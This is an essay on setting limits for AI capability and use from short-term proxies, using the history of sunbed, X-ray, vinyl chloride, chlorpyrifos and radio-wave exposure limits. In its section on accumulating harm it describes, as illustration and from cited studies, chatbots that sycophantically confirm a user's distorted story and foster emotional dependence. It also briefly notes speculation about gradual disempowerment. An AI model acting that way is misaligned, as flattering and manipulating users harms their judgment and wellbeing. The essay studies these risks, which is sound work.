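# Setting limits on AI capability and use from short-term proxies for long-run harm

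## Exposure limits, slow harms and early signs

An exposure limit restricts people's exposure to something such as solvent vapour in a workshop, noise, or ultraviolet light from a sunbed. It can cap the intensity, the duration or both. Regulators often can't wait for the harm they most want to prevent, because it appears years after exposure begins. They instead base the limit on a proxy for that harm, an early effect or measurement such as a burn or a change in the blood.

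The same difficulty arises with artificial intelligence. Some of the harms people fear from AI would build up over years of daily use, or across a whole society, while the available tests and studies mostly cover minutes or weeks. Any limit set now therefore has to be based on a proxy that can be observed now, and it may or may not reduce the slow harm along with the proxy.

### Who sets limits

Several bodies publish exposure limits for American workplaces, often for the same chemicals, and not all of these limits are legally binding. OSHA, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration, sets limits that have legal force. NIOSH, a federal research institute, recommends limits to OSHA. ACGIH, a private scientific association of industrial hygienists, publishes Threshold Limit Values, which are advisory. OSHA took most of its limits from ACGIH's 1968 list soon after 1970. It has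 not updated them since and says many are outdated.

ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* defines a Threshold Limit Value as a level of exposure that ACGIH believes nearly all workers could experience day after day for a working lifetime without ill effect. Some people will still fall ill below it, and it is not a fine line between safe and dangerous. Many substances need more than one limit. A limit on the eight-hour average guards against slow effects, and a fifteen-minute limit guards against irritation and other quick effects. A worker who stays within the fifteen-minute limit may still be harmed if their daily average is too high.

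### Sunburn and skin cancer

Ultraviolet light reddens skin within hours and can cause skin cancer years or decades later. The delay between exposure and harm is called the latency.

The dose is intensity multiplied by time. For sunburn the intensity needs a correction first, because some wavelengths redden skin far more than others. Photobiologists multiply the lamp's output at each wavelength, E(λ), by a weight ε(λ) for how strongly that wavelength burns, and add up the results:

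dose = t × Σ E(λ) · ε(λ) · Δλ

Here t is the time in seconds, Δλ is the width of each slice of the spectrum, and the dose is in joules per square metre. A person's minimal erythemal dose is the smallest dose that leaves a just perceptible reddening (erythema) 8 to 24 hours later. According to OSHwiki, a European encyclopedia of workplace safety, sensitive skin burns after 15 to 30 minutes of midday summer sun, and moderately pigmented skin after one to two hours.

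A dose–response curve relates the amount of exposure to the size or frequency of an effect. Sunburn has a threshold dose below which nothing visible happens, and above it the burn gets worse as the dose rises. For skin cancer, a larger dose raises the probability of a tumour, and scientists know of no dose below which the probability is zero.

The European limit on sunbed output is based on sunburn. A scientific committee advising the European Commission explained the limit in a 2006 opinion, reprinted in GreenFacts' *Sunbeds & UV radiation*. The committee reasoned that a session should last at least ten minutes, because a small timing error in a shorter, more intense session can burn the customer. The dose over those ten minutes should not exceed the customer's minimal erythemal dose. The committee settled on 0.3 watts per square metre, weighted by how readily each wavelength burns skin,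 which is about the strength of the noon summer sun in Darwin. Ten minutes at that level delivers 180 joules per square metre, and skin that burns easily reddens at about 200.

That calculation is sound for burns. The committee openly said that it could make no statement about cancer risk, and it called any yearly cap on dose "arbitrary and subjective". By then, British dermatologists had proposed a cap of 20 sessions a year, or roughly 4,000 joules per square metre, and the International Electrotechnical Commission allowed 15,000 joules per square metre a year.

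A decade later the European Commission asked a successor body, the Scientific Committee on Health, Environmental and Emerging Risks (SCHEER), whether 0.3 watts per square metre protected sunbed users well enough. In its *Opinion on Biological effects of ultraviolet radiation relevant to health* (2016), SCHEER concluded that no value of intensity or dose could ensure protection. By then the committee could cite estimates that sunbeds accounted for 3,438 of the 63,942 new melanomas a year in a group of European countries, and for about 800 deaths. Melanoma risk was about 15% higher for people who had ever used a sunbed and 75% higher for those who started young.

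These figures show that sunbeds cause cancer, but not how much they would have caused under a well-enforced burn limit, because enforcement was poor. When ten EU countries inspected tanning salons in 2008 and 2009, between 10% and 90% of the machines broke the rules. The burn limit probably did some good, since the 2006 committee thought avoiding sunburn might also lower the risk of melanoma.

Still, sunburn may not track skin cancer risk closely, for two reasons. First, the weights ε(λ) in the unit of dose reflect how strongly each wavelength reddens skin, so long-wave ultraviolet (UVA), which burns very weakly, counts for almost nothing per watt. Yet sunbeds emit mostly UVA, and SCHEER found growing evidence that UVA also causes mutations. Second, sunburn depends roughly on the total dose, however fast it arrives, but in mice the same total dose causes more skin cancer when researchers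 deliver it weakly or in many small portions, according to the studies that the 2006 committee reviewed. If human skin behaves the same way, which nobody has shown, then spreading sessions out to avoid a burn would not reduce the cancer risk and might increase it.

### Why regulators use proxies at all

If regulators wait for the full harm to appear before setting limits, more people are exposed in the meantime. The 2006 committee noted that sunbeds had come into wide use only in the 1990s, so the full toll of cancers would not emerge for years.

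Researchers also cannot speed things up by experiment. They can redden a patch of a volunteer's skin and watch it fade, but they cannot ethically give volunteers tumours to find out what dose it takes. *Conceptual basis for the development of guidance for the use of biomarkers* (Hernández‐Jerez, Bennekou and colleagues, 2024) notes that human studies of food chemicals are not always available or even possible, which is why assessors turn to animals, cell cultures and computer models. A sensitive early marker is also attractive because it can appear while organ damage is still preventable, but according to the same report, scientists have not validated most such markers.

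Long-term limits are often based on short-term data. ICNIRP (2013), the international commission that writes guidelines on non-ionizing radiation, had few threshold data for long-term exposure to visible and infrared light, so it based its guidelines on short-term data. Early limits on X-rays and on vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, were also based on effects that appeared quickly. It can take a long time for limits to cover the slow harm. ICNIRP's eight-hour limits for ultraviolet light do not cover skin cancer, and its *Annual Report 2025* lists guidance on long-term ultraviolet exposure as still in preparation.

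### Three ways a proxy can relate to a harm

Some proxies are an early stage of the harm itself. *Biomarkers in clinical epidemiology studies* describes how exposure leads to a dose in the tissue, then an early biological effect, altered function and finally disease. Its example of an early effect is a trace of the protein albumin in the urine of people with high blood sugar, a common warning of kidney trouble. If the disease can develop only through this stage, a limit that prevents the stage also prevents the disease. But some early changes never lead to disease. *Guidance on the assessment of the biological relevance of data*, from the European Food Safety Authority, cautions that a marker of effect does not necessarily distinguish adverse effects from harmless ones, so a limit based on it may be stricter than the harm requires.

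In other cases the proxy is a different effect of the same exposure. Ultraviolet light causes both sunburn and skin cancer, but the early burn comes from a stress response to damaged RNA, while the cancer comes from mutations in DNA. Sunburn long looked like an early stage of skin cancer because most writers on the subject blamed both on damaged DNA. *The ribotoxic stress response drives acute inflammation, cell death, and epidermal thickening* (Vind, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary mice with mice lacking the gene for ZAK, a protein that triggers the stress response when ribosomes (the cell's protein factories) jam on damaged RNA. Six to eight hours after the same dose of ultraviolet, the ordinary mice had inflamed skin and the mice without the gene did not. A chemical that jams ribosomes without directly damaging DNA also inflamed the skin of ordinary mice.

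The study used mice given a single dose, and it did not count tumours. The altered mice also developed inflammation by 24 hours, so the alarm explains the speed of the reaction better than it explains the whole reaction. But the result is still troubling for limits, because something that blocked the alarm could remove the early burn and leave the DNA damage unchanged.

Finally, a proxy may measure only the amount of exposure. A lab can measure a solvent, or what the body has turned it into, in a worker's blood or urine. The result shows how much solvent entered the body, but not how it affected the worker.

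Each relation calls for different evidence. For an early stage, regulators need to know how often it goes on to disease. For a parallel effect such as sunburn, they need some reason to think that its dose–response curve tracks that of the slow harm at the doses and schedules people actually encounter. A measure of exposure alone is useful only if regulators already know the curve linking exposure to the slow harm, which they don't for a new hazard. They can divide by uncertainty factors to allow for some of what they don't know, but a margin based on sunburn is still measured from the dose that causes sunburn, not the dose that causes the slow harm.

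### Limits on using AI and limits on what it can do

A use limit is an ordinary exposure limit applied to people's use of AI, such as a cap on the minutes a day that a teenager spends with a companion chatbot (a system designed to keep up an ongoing, human-like relationship with its user). A capability limit applies to the AI system itself. Once the system reaches a set level of tested ability, called the capability threshold, its developer must stop or add safeguards. For sunbeds, the equivalents are a cap on sessions per year and a cap on the lamp's output. The comparison is loose because a brighter lamp is more dangerous, while a more capable AI may or may not be.

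Short-term proxies differ in how directly they relate to harm. Minutes of use measure exposure. A loneliness questionnaire given after a month might detect an early stage of dependence, or something unrelated. A capability test measures what a system could do in the hands of its eventual users, which is even further from any harm that has occurred.

Researchers have rarely linked AI measurements to actual harm. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of how well AI systems live up to ethical principles, from 257 papers. They found no case where anyone had traced a measurement of a single component, such as the model or its data, to a harm users later experienced. Only about 27% of the measures had a stated criterion for judging the result. The review mostly covers fairness, transparency, privacy and trust rather than dangerous capabilities,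 and its search ended in February 2024.

### How harm from AI could accumulate

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes how replies that are each acceptable might add up to harm. Its example is a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who read only one would pass it. But over many sessions, the assistant keeps confirming the same story and fits its reassurance ever more closely to what the person accepts.

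Li and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a finding. They take the mechanism from social media: a service observes someone, infers something, adapts what it shows and then observes the response. One study they cite found that people whose moral outrage won approval online expressed more of it later. They suspect that chatbots tighten this loop, though they call this a hypothesis. A chatbot writes its reply instead of choosing among existing posts, it picks up meaning from what people tell it, it may remember earlier sessions, and someone may tell the same assistant about their job, marriage and shopping.

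Slow harm would be hard to see. A gradual change in someone's confidence leaves no record as clear as a dangerous answer, which anyone can copy and inspect. If a user grows more isolated, using the assistant may be a cause of the isolation, a response to it, or both. Averages can also mislead. Among adolescents, the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some, negative for others and absent for the rest.

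This is a problem for limits set in minutes. The order and content of the exchanges matter as well as the amount, and repetition is also how people learn. A time limit would treat an hour of AI tutoring the same as an hour of flattery. Li and colleagues say that capping the length of conversations would not address all the mechanisms they describe.

### Which harms people have observed

Dependence is the best documented of the long-run harms at issue. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of users who came to rely on chatbots emotionally, some of whom felt responsible for the chatbot. Dependence has been observed, then, but how often AI use causes it is much less clear. In a four-week randomized trial that Li and colleagues describe, the assigned kinds of chatbot and conversation made no significant difference to the outcomes. People who chose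 to use the chatbot more fared worse, but they may have been worse off to begin with. Another study found that AI companions reduced momentary loneliness over a week of use. A regulator using momentary loneliness as the proxy would have taken that as good news, and it may well have been, but it doesn't rule out dependence a year later.

The evidence on weakened judgment comes from short experiments. Ifländer and colleagues cite work in which people who interacted with a sycophantic system, one that agrees with its user too readily, felt surer that they were right and were less willing to repair a conflict. Li and colleagues cite a three-week study in which repeated use of a sycophantic system affected where people sought advice and how satisfying they found real-world company. Whether these effects last, grow or fade over years is conjecture.

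Loss of skill over a working life is also conjecture, for the same reason that applied to sunbeds in 2006. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so nobody has yet spent a career using a general-purpose chatbot. Researchers could use people's performance without the tool after a few months of use as a proxy, but people may recover a rusty skill with practice, which isn't possible for a skill they never learned.

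The most speculative of these harms is a gradual loss of human control over institutions, which some writers call gradual disempowerment. Li and colleagues suggest only that an institution that keeps relying on similar AI recommendations may reinforce the same bias across many decisions. Nobody has observed the larger process. There is also no single person to check for early signs of it, and a court or ministry could keep issuing decisions that each look fine while the people in it slowly stopped making them themselves.

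## Choosing which early effect to regulate by

To set a limit, regulators choose an early effect to prevent, find the dose that produces it, and set the limit below that dose. If they choose the effect badly, careful arithmetic won't help much. Scientists now understand the long-run harm from X-rays and vinyl chloride well enough to say roughly how far off the early limits were, but they still disagree about whether the pesticide chlorpyrifos and radio waves cause long-run harm at the doses people receive.

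### X-rays and reddened skin

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and at first nobody had an instrument that could measure their strength. Operators calibrated a tube by putting a hand in the beam and watching how red it got. Reddening takes a very large dose. Skin exposed to 200-kilovolt X-rays at 30 rad a minute reddens after about 20 minutes, or 600 rad (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Limits use a related unit, the rem, which adjusts for how harmful each kind of radiation is. For X-rays, one rad is one rem. In the mid-1990s the average American received about 0.36 rem a year from all sources.

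The first recommended radiation limit, in 1902, was about 10 rad a day. That was the smallest amount that visibly fogged a photographic plate, and nobody had shown that people could tolerate it.

Arthur Mutscheller did better in a talk of 1924, which he published the following year. He looked at physicians and technicians who worked in shielded X-ray rooms, and estimated their doses from the current and voltage of the tube, its filter, their distance from it and the time they spent there. The answer was about a tenth of a skin-reddening dose a month. None of these people showed any sign of injury. Mutscheller divided by ten for safety and proposed a "tolerance dose" of one hundredth of a skin-reddening dose a month, which he thought the body could take indefinitely. In modern units that is:

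600 rem × 1/100 × 12 months = 72 rem a year

Histories usually round this to 70. Historical slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) list it alongside the limit proposed by the Swedish physicist Rolf Sievert, which was a tenth of a skin-reddening dose per year, or about 60 rem. The agreement may have looked reassuring, but both men had based their limits on skin reddening, so the agreement was not evidence about any other harm.

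Mutscheller's limit could cover only the kinds of injury he could see. Later studies of atomic-bomb survivors found that leukaemia appears 2 to 25 years after irradiation, and solid tumours 25 to 40 years after. X-rays had been discovered 29 years before he gave his talk. If radiation in the shielded rooms was going to give some of those technicians cancer, most of the tumours would not have appeared yet.

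Warnings had come from animal studies, which had shown by 1903 that X-rays could cause cancer. *The Genesis of the Linear No-Threshold Hypothesis* (Klos and Rentetzi, 2026) describes experiments from the same decade in which radiation stunted, deformed or killed the embryos of newts, frogs and chickens. In 1927 the geneticist Hermann Muller showed that X-rays cause heritable mutations in fruit flies and that higher doses cause more of them. He later argued that no dose was free of risk.

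The radiation limits of the 1930s were still based on the idea of a tolerable dose. According to the National Academies' *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine*, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) set a limit of 0.2 roentgen a day in 1934. (The roentgen is an older unit, close to the rem for X-rays.) An American committee chose 0.1 roentgen a day, in 1936 by this account and in 1934 by others. The American limit, about 30 rem a year, still applied to Manhattan Project workers during the war.

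The ICRP issued no specific advice for pregnant women until 1965, although people had known about damage to embryos for half a century. Klos and Rentetzi attribute this delay to a dispute over how to read the evidence at low doses, along with institutional caution and the difficulty of turning genetic theory into a number that employers and hospitals would have to obey.

Radiation dose limits fell a long way once regulators changed the harm they were guarding against. A conference of American, British and Canadian experts in 1949 recommended a limit of about 15 rem a year for the bone marrow, and in 1957 the ICRP recommended 5 rem a year for workers. Much of the worry by then was about inherited damage. An early analysis of the children of atomic-bomb survivors had seemed to show a change in the ratio of boys to girls, and experiments on flies and mammals also suggested inherited damage.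 The analysis of the survivors' children turned out to be wrong. But by 1961 leukaemia was rising among the survivors themselves, and solid tumours followed. Regulators had lowered the limit largely because of inherited damage, and then found that they also needed the lower limit to protect against cancer, another slow harm.

In 1977 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) kept its limit of 5 rem a year for radiation workers but justified it differently. Data from atomic bomb survivors suggested about one fatal cancer per 10,000 people for each rem. Workers in industries regarded as safe had about a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of dying in an accident. Since most radiation workers would receive less than 1 rem a year, their average risk would be no higher. In the 1980s researchers revised the survivors' doses downwards and counted more cancers, which raised the estimate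 to four fatal cancers per 10,000 people per rem. In response, the ICRP lowered the limit in 1990 to 10 rem over five years.

American law still allows 5 rem a year, under *Occupational dose limits for adults* in the Code of Federal Regulations. Mutscheller's limit of 70 rem a year was roughly 14 times that, and 35 times the ICRP's yearly average of 2 rem, though the comparison is inexact because modern limits weight the dose to each organ by its risk. Part of the difference reflects a lower tolerance for risk today, but few people in 1925 would have called Mutscheller's limit tolerable if they had known the risk of cancer. By the 1990 estimate, a year at that limit adds about a 2.8% chance of fatal cancer, and ten years add more than 25%.

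Mutscheller was roughly right about skin. In 1993 the American advisory council on radiation still recommended a separate limit of 50 rem a year to prevent visible damage to tissues such as skin, not much below his limit of 70. Such damage has a threshold, as sunburn does, because it appears only when radiation kills many cells. But cancer can start from a change in one surviving cell, so reddened skin was a bad proxy for cancer even though it was a good one for burns.

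The difference also affects whether staying under the limit is enough. It is enough if the harm has a threshold, but if the risk falls steadily with the dose, going lower reduces the risk further. American rules have long required employers to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" as well as under the limit. On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed to drop this requirement and leave the dose limits unchanged. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the agency still considers the no-threshold model the best basis for regulation, but says that people have come to read "reasonably achievable" as "possible", at considerable cost and with little gain in safety. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sees no technical case for the change. The NRC may be right about the costs, but under the model it has kept, a worker who receives 4 rem a year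 runs four times the added risk of one who receives 1 rem, and both are within the limit.

### Vinyl chloride and anaesthesia

American companies began producing vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, commercially in 1939, and for a long time people worried more about fire than about poisoning. Until 1974 the legal ceiling in American workplaces was 500 parts per million (ppm) of air.

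ACGIH, the association of industrial hygienists, had suggested that figure from human experience and single exposures of animals, according to *The Toxicity of Vinyl Chloride as Determined by Repeated Exposure* (Torkelson, Oyen and Rowe, 1961). The figure may have been based on anaesthesia, the only significant effect anyone had found from a short exposure, though the paper does not say so outright. There had been some interest in using the gas as an anaesthetic for surgery.

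Torkelson and his co-authors at Dow Chemical studied repeated exposure to vinyl chloride by keeping animals in chambers of the gas for seven hours a day, five days a week. Rats that breathed 500 ppm for four and a half months grew normally and looked healthy, but under the microscope their livers and kidneys had changed. The researchers then exposed rats, guinea pigs, rabbits and dogs to lower concentrations for about six months. At 200 ppm the rabbits had damaged livers and the rats had enlarged ones. At 100 ppm the only finding was that the rats' livers were slightly heavy, and at 50 ppm the researchers attributed no effect to the gas.

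This was puzzling because people had been working under a 500 ppm limit with no reported injuries. Torkelson and colleagues offered three possible explanations. Sustained exposure at that level was unlikely, since it would take a serious leak of a very flammable gas. The damage also seemed to heal, since the rats' livers were normal or close to it after six to eight weeks of clean air. Or workers may have had slight liver damage that went unnoticed because it caused no symptoms.

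They recommended keeping nearly every measurement below 100 ppm and the average below 50 ppm. They acknowledged that 100 ppm might seem to leave no margin of safety, since it had affected the rats, but they were reassured by the long history of human exposure at 500 ppm. That reassurance is hard to reconcile with their own suggestion that the injuries could have escaped notice. Still, their advice was far stricter than the legal ceiling, which stayed at 500 ppm. Dow says that it had adopted its own 50 ppm guideline in 1960.

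On 22 January 1974 federal officials learned that several workers at a B.F. Goodrich plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma of the liver. This cancer struck no more than 20 or 30 Americans a year, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*. The plant's physician, John Creech, had made the connection. A table the CDC published that year shows that the first four patients had worked with PVC for 14 to 27 years before they fell ill.

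More cases soon came to light. Heath, Falk and Creech (1975), in *Characteristics of cases of angiosarcoma of the liver among vinyl chloride workers*, counted 13 cases at four American plants, at least 400 times the expected number. Diagnosis came an average of 20.3 years after a worker's first contact with vinyl chloride. The earliest case dated from 1961, the year the Dow study came out.

The rarity of the disease probably helped. A doctor who sees three angiosarcomas in one factory knows that something is wrong, but thirteen extra cases of a common cancer, spread over four plants and many years, could easily have looked like chance.

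No one could have predicted the cancer from the anaesthesia, which comes on quickly and wears off in clean air, whereas the cancer takes decades. Dow's scientists later suggested that the cancer came from something the body turns the gas into, not from the gas itself. If so, the amount that makes a worker drowsy has no particular relation to the amount that starts a tumour.

The 1961 study used a better proxy, since it found damage in the organ where the cancers arose. It still could not have shown most cancers, because the researchers killed their animals after about six months, or at most eight weeks later. A heavier liver that shrinks again also does not look much like an early tumour. Some chronic harm from vinyl chloride was already known by the 1970s. NIOSH notes that liver damage and a bone disease of the hands and feet had been familiar for several years before anyone realised that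 the chemical caused liver cancer. Some experiments had also produced tumours in animals, but at concentrations far above those in factories, according to the 1974 report reprinted in CDC (1997).

OSHA's *Standard for Exposure to Vinyl Chloride* (1974) describes how quickly the agency then lowered the limit. The researcher Cesare Maltoni had found angiosarcomas in rats at 250 ppm, so on 5 April OSHA imposed an emergency ceiling of 50 ppm. Ten days later it heard from Industrial Bio-Test, a commercial laboratory, that two of 200 mice had developed the same cancer after about seven months at 50 ppm. Investigators later found that Bio-Test had falsified much of its other work, so its results need some support. Dow's summary of Maltoni's experiments provides that support, reporting one angiosarcoma and one kidney tumour at 50 ppm in rats that had lived for 135 weeks.

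Manufacturers argued against going much lower. They said that if people were as sensitive as rodents, there would already have been an epidemic. They also argued that the lower levels elsewhere might be safe, because most of the sick workers had cleaned out reactors, where exposure was very high. Dow added that there was no cancer among 335 of its employees who were followed for seven years.

OSHA rejected all of this, mainly because of latency. A lower dose might take longer to cause a tumour, so less exposed workers might have had no tumours only because it was too early to look. Investigators had not traced about three-quarters of the employees with the longest exposure. The Dow group was small and left out many of the people who had been exposed for more than 20 years.

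In October the agency set a limit of 1 ppm averaged over eight hours, with a ceiling of 5 ppm over any 15 minutes. It thought that nobody could identify a safe level from the evidence, so it based the limit on feasibility instead of the proxy. The firms shaping PVC into products could reach 1 ppm almost at once, and the makers of the gas and the plastic could reach it in time. A court upheld the rule, and OSHA's *Vinyl Chloride (Chloroethylene)* page gives the same figures today.

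The exposure ceiling fell a hundredfold, from 500 ppm to 5. Torkelson and his colleagues had recommended an average of 50 ppm, which is 50 times the average the law now allows. Regulating by slight liver damage instead of anaesthesia would have helped a great deal, but workers would still have breathed a concentration that gave rodents cancer.

### Chlorpyrifos and a blood enzyme

Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide that American farmers have used since 1965. It blocks acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that clears away a chemical messenger between nerve cells, so the messenger builds up and the nerves keep firing. A high enough dose poisons people in the same way.

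The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long regulated chlorpyrifos by this effect. Its usual starting point is the dose that reduces the enzyme's activity in red blood cells by 10%. This is a sound guard against poisoning, because blocking the enzyme is an early stage of poisoning and a 10% drop is much smaller than the drop that makes someone ill.

The dispute is over chlorpyrifos's effect on children's brains. *Seven-Year Neurodevelopmental Scores and Prenatal Exposure to Chlorpyrifos* (Rauh, Arunajadai, Horton and colleagues, 2011) followed 265 New York children whose umbilical-cord blood had been tested for chlorpyrifos at birth. For each standard deviation increase in exposure, IQ at age seven was 1.4% lower and working memory 2.8% lower. These differences are small for one child but would matter across a population.

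Nobody measured the enzyme in those children, but critics and defenders of the studies have mostly assumed that exposure was too low to block much of it. If so, either chlorpyrifos harms the developing brain by some other route or something else explains the scores. Some evidence supports another route. Carr and colleagues reported in 2014 that low doses changed the level of a different signalling chemical in young rats' brains without inhibiting cholinesterase there. Mie, Rudén and Grandjean (2018), in *Safety of Safety Evaluation of Pesticides*, re-examined the raw data from a rat study that the manufacturer had commissioned, and found a change in the size of part of the brain at every dose tested, which the original summary had not reported.

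Defenders of the enzyme limit reply that the New York result comes from one group of children in one city, many of them poor and exposed to other pollutants. For years Columbia University, which ran the study, did not give the EPA the raw data. Scientists also don't agree on a mechanism, which makes it hard to say what dose would be safe. When EPA staff proposed in 2016 to calculate a limit from the children's blood levels, most of the agency's outside advisers thought it was too early to rely so heavily on a single study. But they also thought the evidence pointed to harm at doses too low to cause a 10% drop in the enzyme.

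The EPA has changed its position several times since. In 2020 it called the science on brain development unresolved and went back to basing its limits on the enzyme. In 2021, under a court order, it ended all use on food crops. Another court threw out that decision in 2023 because the agency had not properly considered keeping some uses, and in December 2024 the EPA proposed to allow use on 11 crops and end it on the rest. Faced with the same uncertainty, the European Food Safety Authority concluded in 2019 that it could not set any safe level, citing possible DNA damage as well as the effects on brain development, and the EU withdrew its approval of chlorpyrifos the next year. In May 2025 members of the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, agreed to phase chlorpyrifos out worldwide, with exemptions for certain uses.

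Later in 2025, Peterson and colleagues published *Brain Abnormalities in Children Exposed Prenatally to the Pesticide Chlorpyrifos*, which reported brain scans of 270 young people. Higher exposure before birth was associated with differences in brain structure and slower fine movements. This makes it harder to dismiss the test scores as noise. But the participants came from the same New York cohort, so anything that distorted the earlier comparison could have distorted this one too.

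On balance, the enzyme looks like an unsafe proxy for brain development. Low doses have not been proven to harm children, but the enzyme test would give the same reassuring result whether or not they did.

### Radio waves and heat

Radio waves from phones and masts warm the body slightly. ICNIRP, the commission on non-ionizing radiation, took heating as the effect to prevent in its 2020 guidelines on radio frequencies. It started from 4 watts of absorbed power per kilogram of body weight, which it judged too little to raise core temperature by more than 1 °C, and set the whole-body limit for the public at 0.08 watts per kilogram. Separate limits cover the head and other parts of the body, where a phone delivers most of its energy. The American limits, set in 1996, also start from 4 watts per kilogram, because animals in experiments stopped performing learned tasks at about that level.

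Critics of these limits think they repeat the mistake made with X-rays, when limits were based on a quick, visible effect and a slow cancer went unnoticed. Their best evidence comes from rats. In 2018 the US National Toxicology Program reported on rats exposed to phone-type radiation for about nine hours a day over two years. At the highest dose, five or six males in each group of 90 developed a rare heart tumour, compared with none of the 90 unexposed males. Mevissen, Ducray, Ward and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 animal studies for the World Health Organization in *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies*. They rated the evidence for these heart tumours, and for a type of brain tumour, as high-certainty in male rats.

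The other side points out that radio waves carry far too little energy to break chemical bonds in DNA, as X-rays can, and that nobody has established another way for them to cause cancer without heating. The rats also absorbed far more radiation than people do. The highest dose was 6 watts per kilogram over the whole body, 75 times the public limit, and even the lowest was nearly 19 times the limit. The exposed males also lived longer than the unexposed ones, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

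The human evidence is mostly reassuring. *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk in the general and working population* (Karipidis, Baaken, Loney and colleagues, 2024), also written for the World Health Organization, concluded with moderate certainty that mobile phones probably do not raise the risk of brain cancer. A European study of more than 250,000 phone users, published the same year, did not find more brain tumours among the heaviest callers after about seven years. Some earlier studies found a link, but many asked people who already had a tumour to remember how much they had used a phone. The World Health Organization's cancer agency relied partly on such studies when it classed radio waves as possibly carcinogenic in 2011.

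Some doubt remains. Solid tumours can take 25 to 40 years to appear after exposure to ionizing radiation, and most people have not used mobile phones for much longer than that. In 2021 an American court accepted the government's reasons on cancer for keeping the 1996 limits, but told it to explain why the limits protected people from other kinds of harm. In January 2026 the US health department said it would study the subject again.

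So far, though, heating seems to have served well enough as a proxy, despite having no known connection with the cancer that critics fear. People write more about limits that failed than about limits that worked, so famous cases like X-rays and vinyl chloride make proxies look worse than they are. Someone who had learned only from vinyl chloride might have cut radio limits a hundredfold in the 1990s, at great expense and, as far as anyone can tell, without any benefit.

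### What to ask before adopting a proxy

A regulator considering a proxy should ask whether the same process produces both the early effect and the slow harm. If it does, the regulator has some reason to expect that preventing one will reduce the other. The process has to be identified fairly specifically. Radiation causes both burns and cancer by damaging cells, but burns depend on how many cells die, while cancer depends on what happens to the cells that survive. That difference was enough to make Mutscheller's limit many times too high. Scientists can also be wrong about the mechanism for a long time, as they were about sunburn.

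If the answer is "no", the proxy may still be the best one available. But the limit is then known to prevent only the early effect, so someone has to look for the slow harm directly, for instance by following the most exposed people for decades.

The regulator should also list the slow harms that the proxy could not detect. This is best done before the results come in, when nobody yet has a reassuring number to defend. In 1961 the list for vinyl chloride could have been short: any cancer that takes more than eight months to appear in a rat, and any injury that workers cannot feel. A good proxy result is no evidence against the harms on the list, so the regulator should not describe the limit as protecting anyone from them.

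## Converting the early effect into a limit

Once regulators have chosen an early effect to prevent, they have to turn it into an exposure limit. For chemicals, toxicologists usually take a dose that did no visible harm in a short study and divide it by uncertainty factors to allow for what the study could not show. For noise, an American committee in the 1960s decided how much temporary hearing loss was acceptable after a day's work, and treated every exposure that caused that much as equally dangerous over a career. Researchers have since compared both methods with long-run outcomes, and found that dividing by uncertainty factors works fairly well, within limits, but that the noise rule does not.

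### Dividing by uncertainty factors

The calculation starts from a point of departure, which is often the highest dose at which researchers saw no adverse effect in animals. Dourson and Stara (1983), in *Regulatory History and Experimental Support of Uncertainty (Safety) Factors*, give the general formula:

acceptable daily intake = no-effect dose ÷ uncertainty factor

The acceptable daily intake is the amount that people, including unusually sensitive people, could take in every day over the long term without any expected harm. Toxicologists state it in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The uncertainty factor is the product of several smaller factors, one for each thing the study leaves open:

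| What the study leaves open | Usual factor |
|---|---|
| How people compare with the test animals | 10 |
| How much people differ from one another | 10 |
| What lifelong exposure would do, if the study was short | 10 |
| Which dose is harmless, if even the lowest dose tested did harm | 1 to 10 |
| What a missing study would have shown | Set case by case |

The last row comes from the EPA's *A Review of the Reference Dose and Reference Concentration Processes* (2002). It covers, for example, a missing study that might have shown children to be more sensitive than adults.

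Suppose that rats eat a new pesticide for 90 days, and that the highest dose that does them no harm is 50 milligrams per kilogram a day. Nobody has run a longer study. The limit is then:

50 ÷ (10 × 10 × 10) = 0.05 mg/kg a day

Years later someone runs a two-year study, which is most of a rat's life, and finds harm at every dose above 2.5. Toxicologists no longer need the factor for longer exposure, because they have now measured what it stood for:

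2.5 ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.025 mg/kg a day

The harmless dose fell by a factor of 20 as the exposure got longer, but the formula had allowed for a factor of only 10, so the first limit was twice as high as it should have been.

People who took in the first limit every day would not necessarily have come to harm, since 0.05 is a fiftieth of what the rats tolerated for two years. But the toxicologists meant to leave a hundredfold margin for the differences between rats and people and among people, and they left only a fiftyfold one. Whether that was enough depends on how large those differences actually are.

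### Where the tens come from

In 1954 Lehman and Fitzhugh, of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), suggested dividing the no-effect dose from a long animal study by 100. They reasoned that people might be more sensitive than animals, that some people are ill, and that a diet contains many additives that might act together. Later writers split the 100 into two factors of 10. When only shorter studies existed, the FDA divided by 1,000 if it had results from two species and by 2,000 if it had them from one. If there are good data on people who have swallowed the substance for a long time, assessors can divide by only 10.

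These are round numbers, and Dourson and Stara looked for evidence that they were about right. For the step from animals to people, they assumed that species are equally sensitive to a given dose per unit of body surface. Small animals have more surface for their weight, so the dose per kilogram has to fall by the cube root of the ratio of body weights:

factor = ∛(70 ÷ w)

In this formula, 70 is the weight of an average person in kilograms and w is the weight of the animal. The factor is about 6 for a rat weighing 0.33 kilograms, so 10 is more than enough, but it is about 13 for a 30-gram mouse, so 10 is slightly too small. Actual comparisons vary much more than this formula suggests. For a group of metallic poisons, people were between 2.5 and 152 times as sensitive as rats, with an average of about 12.

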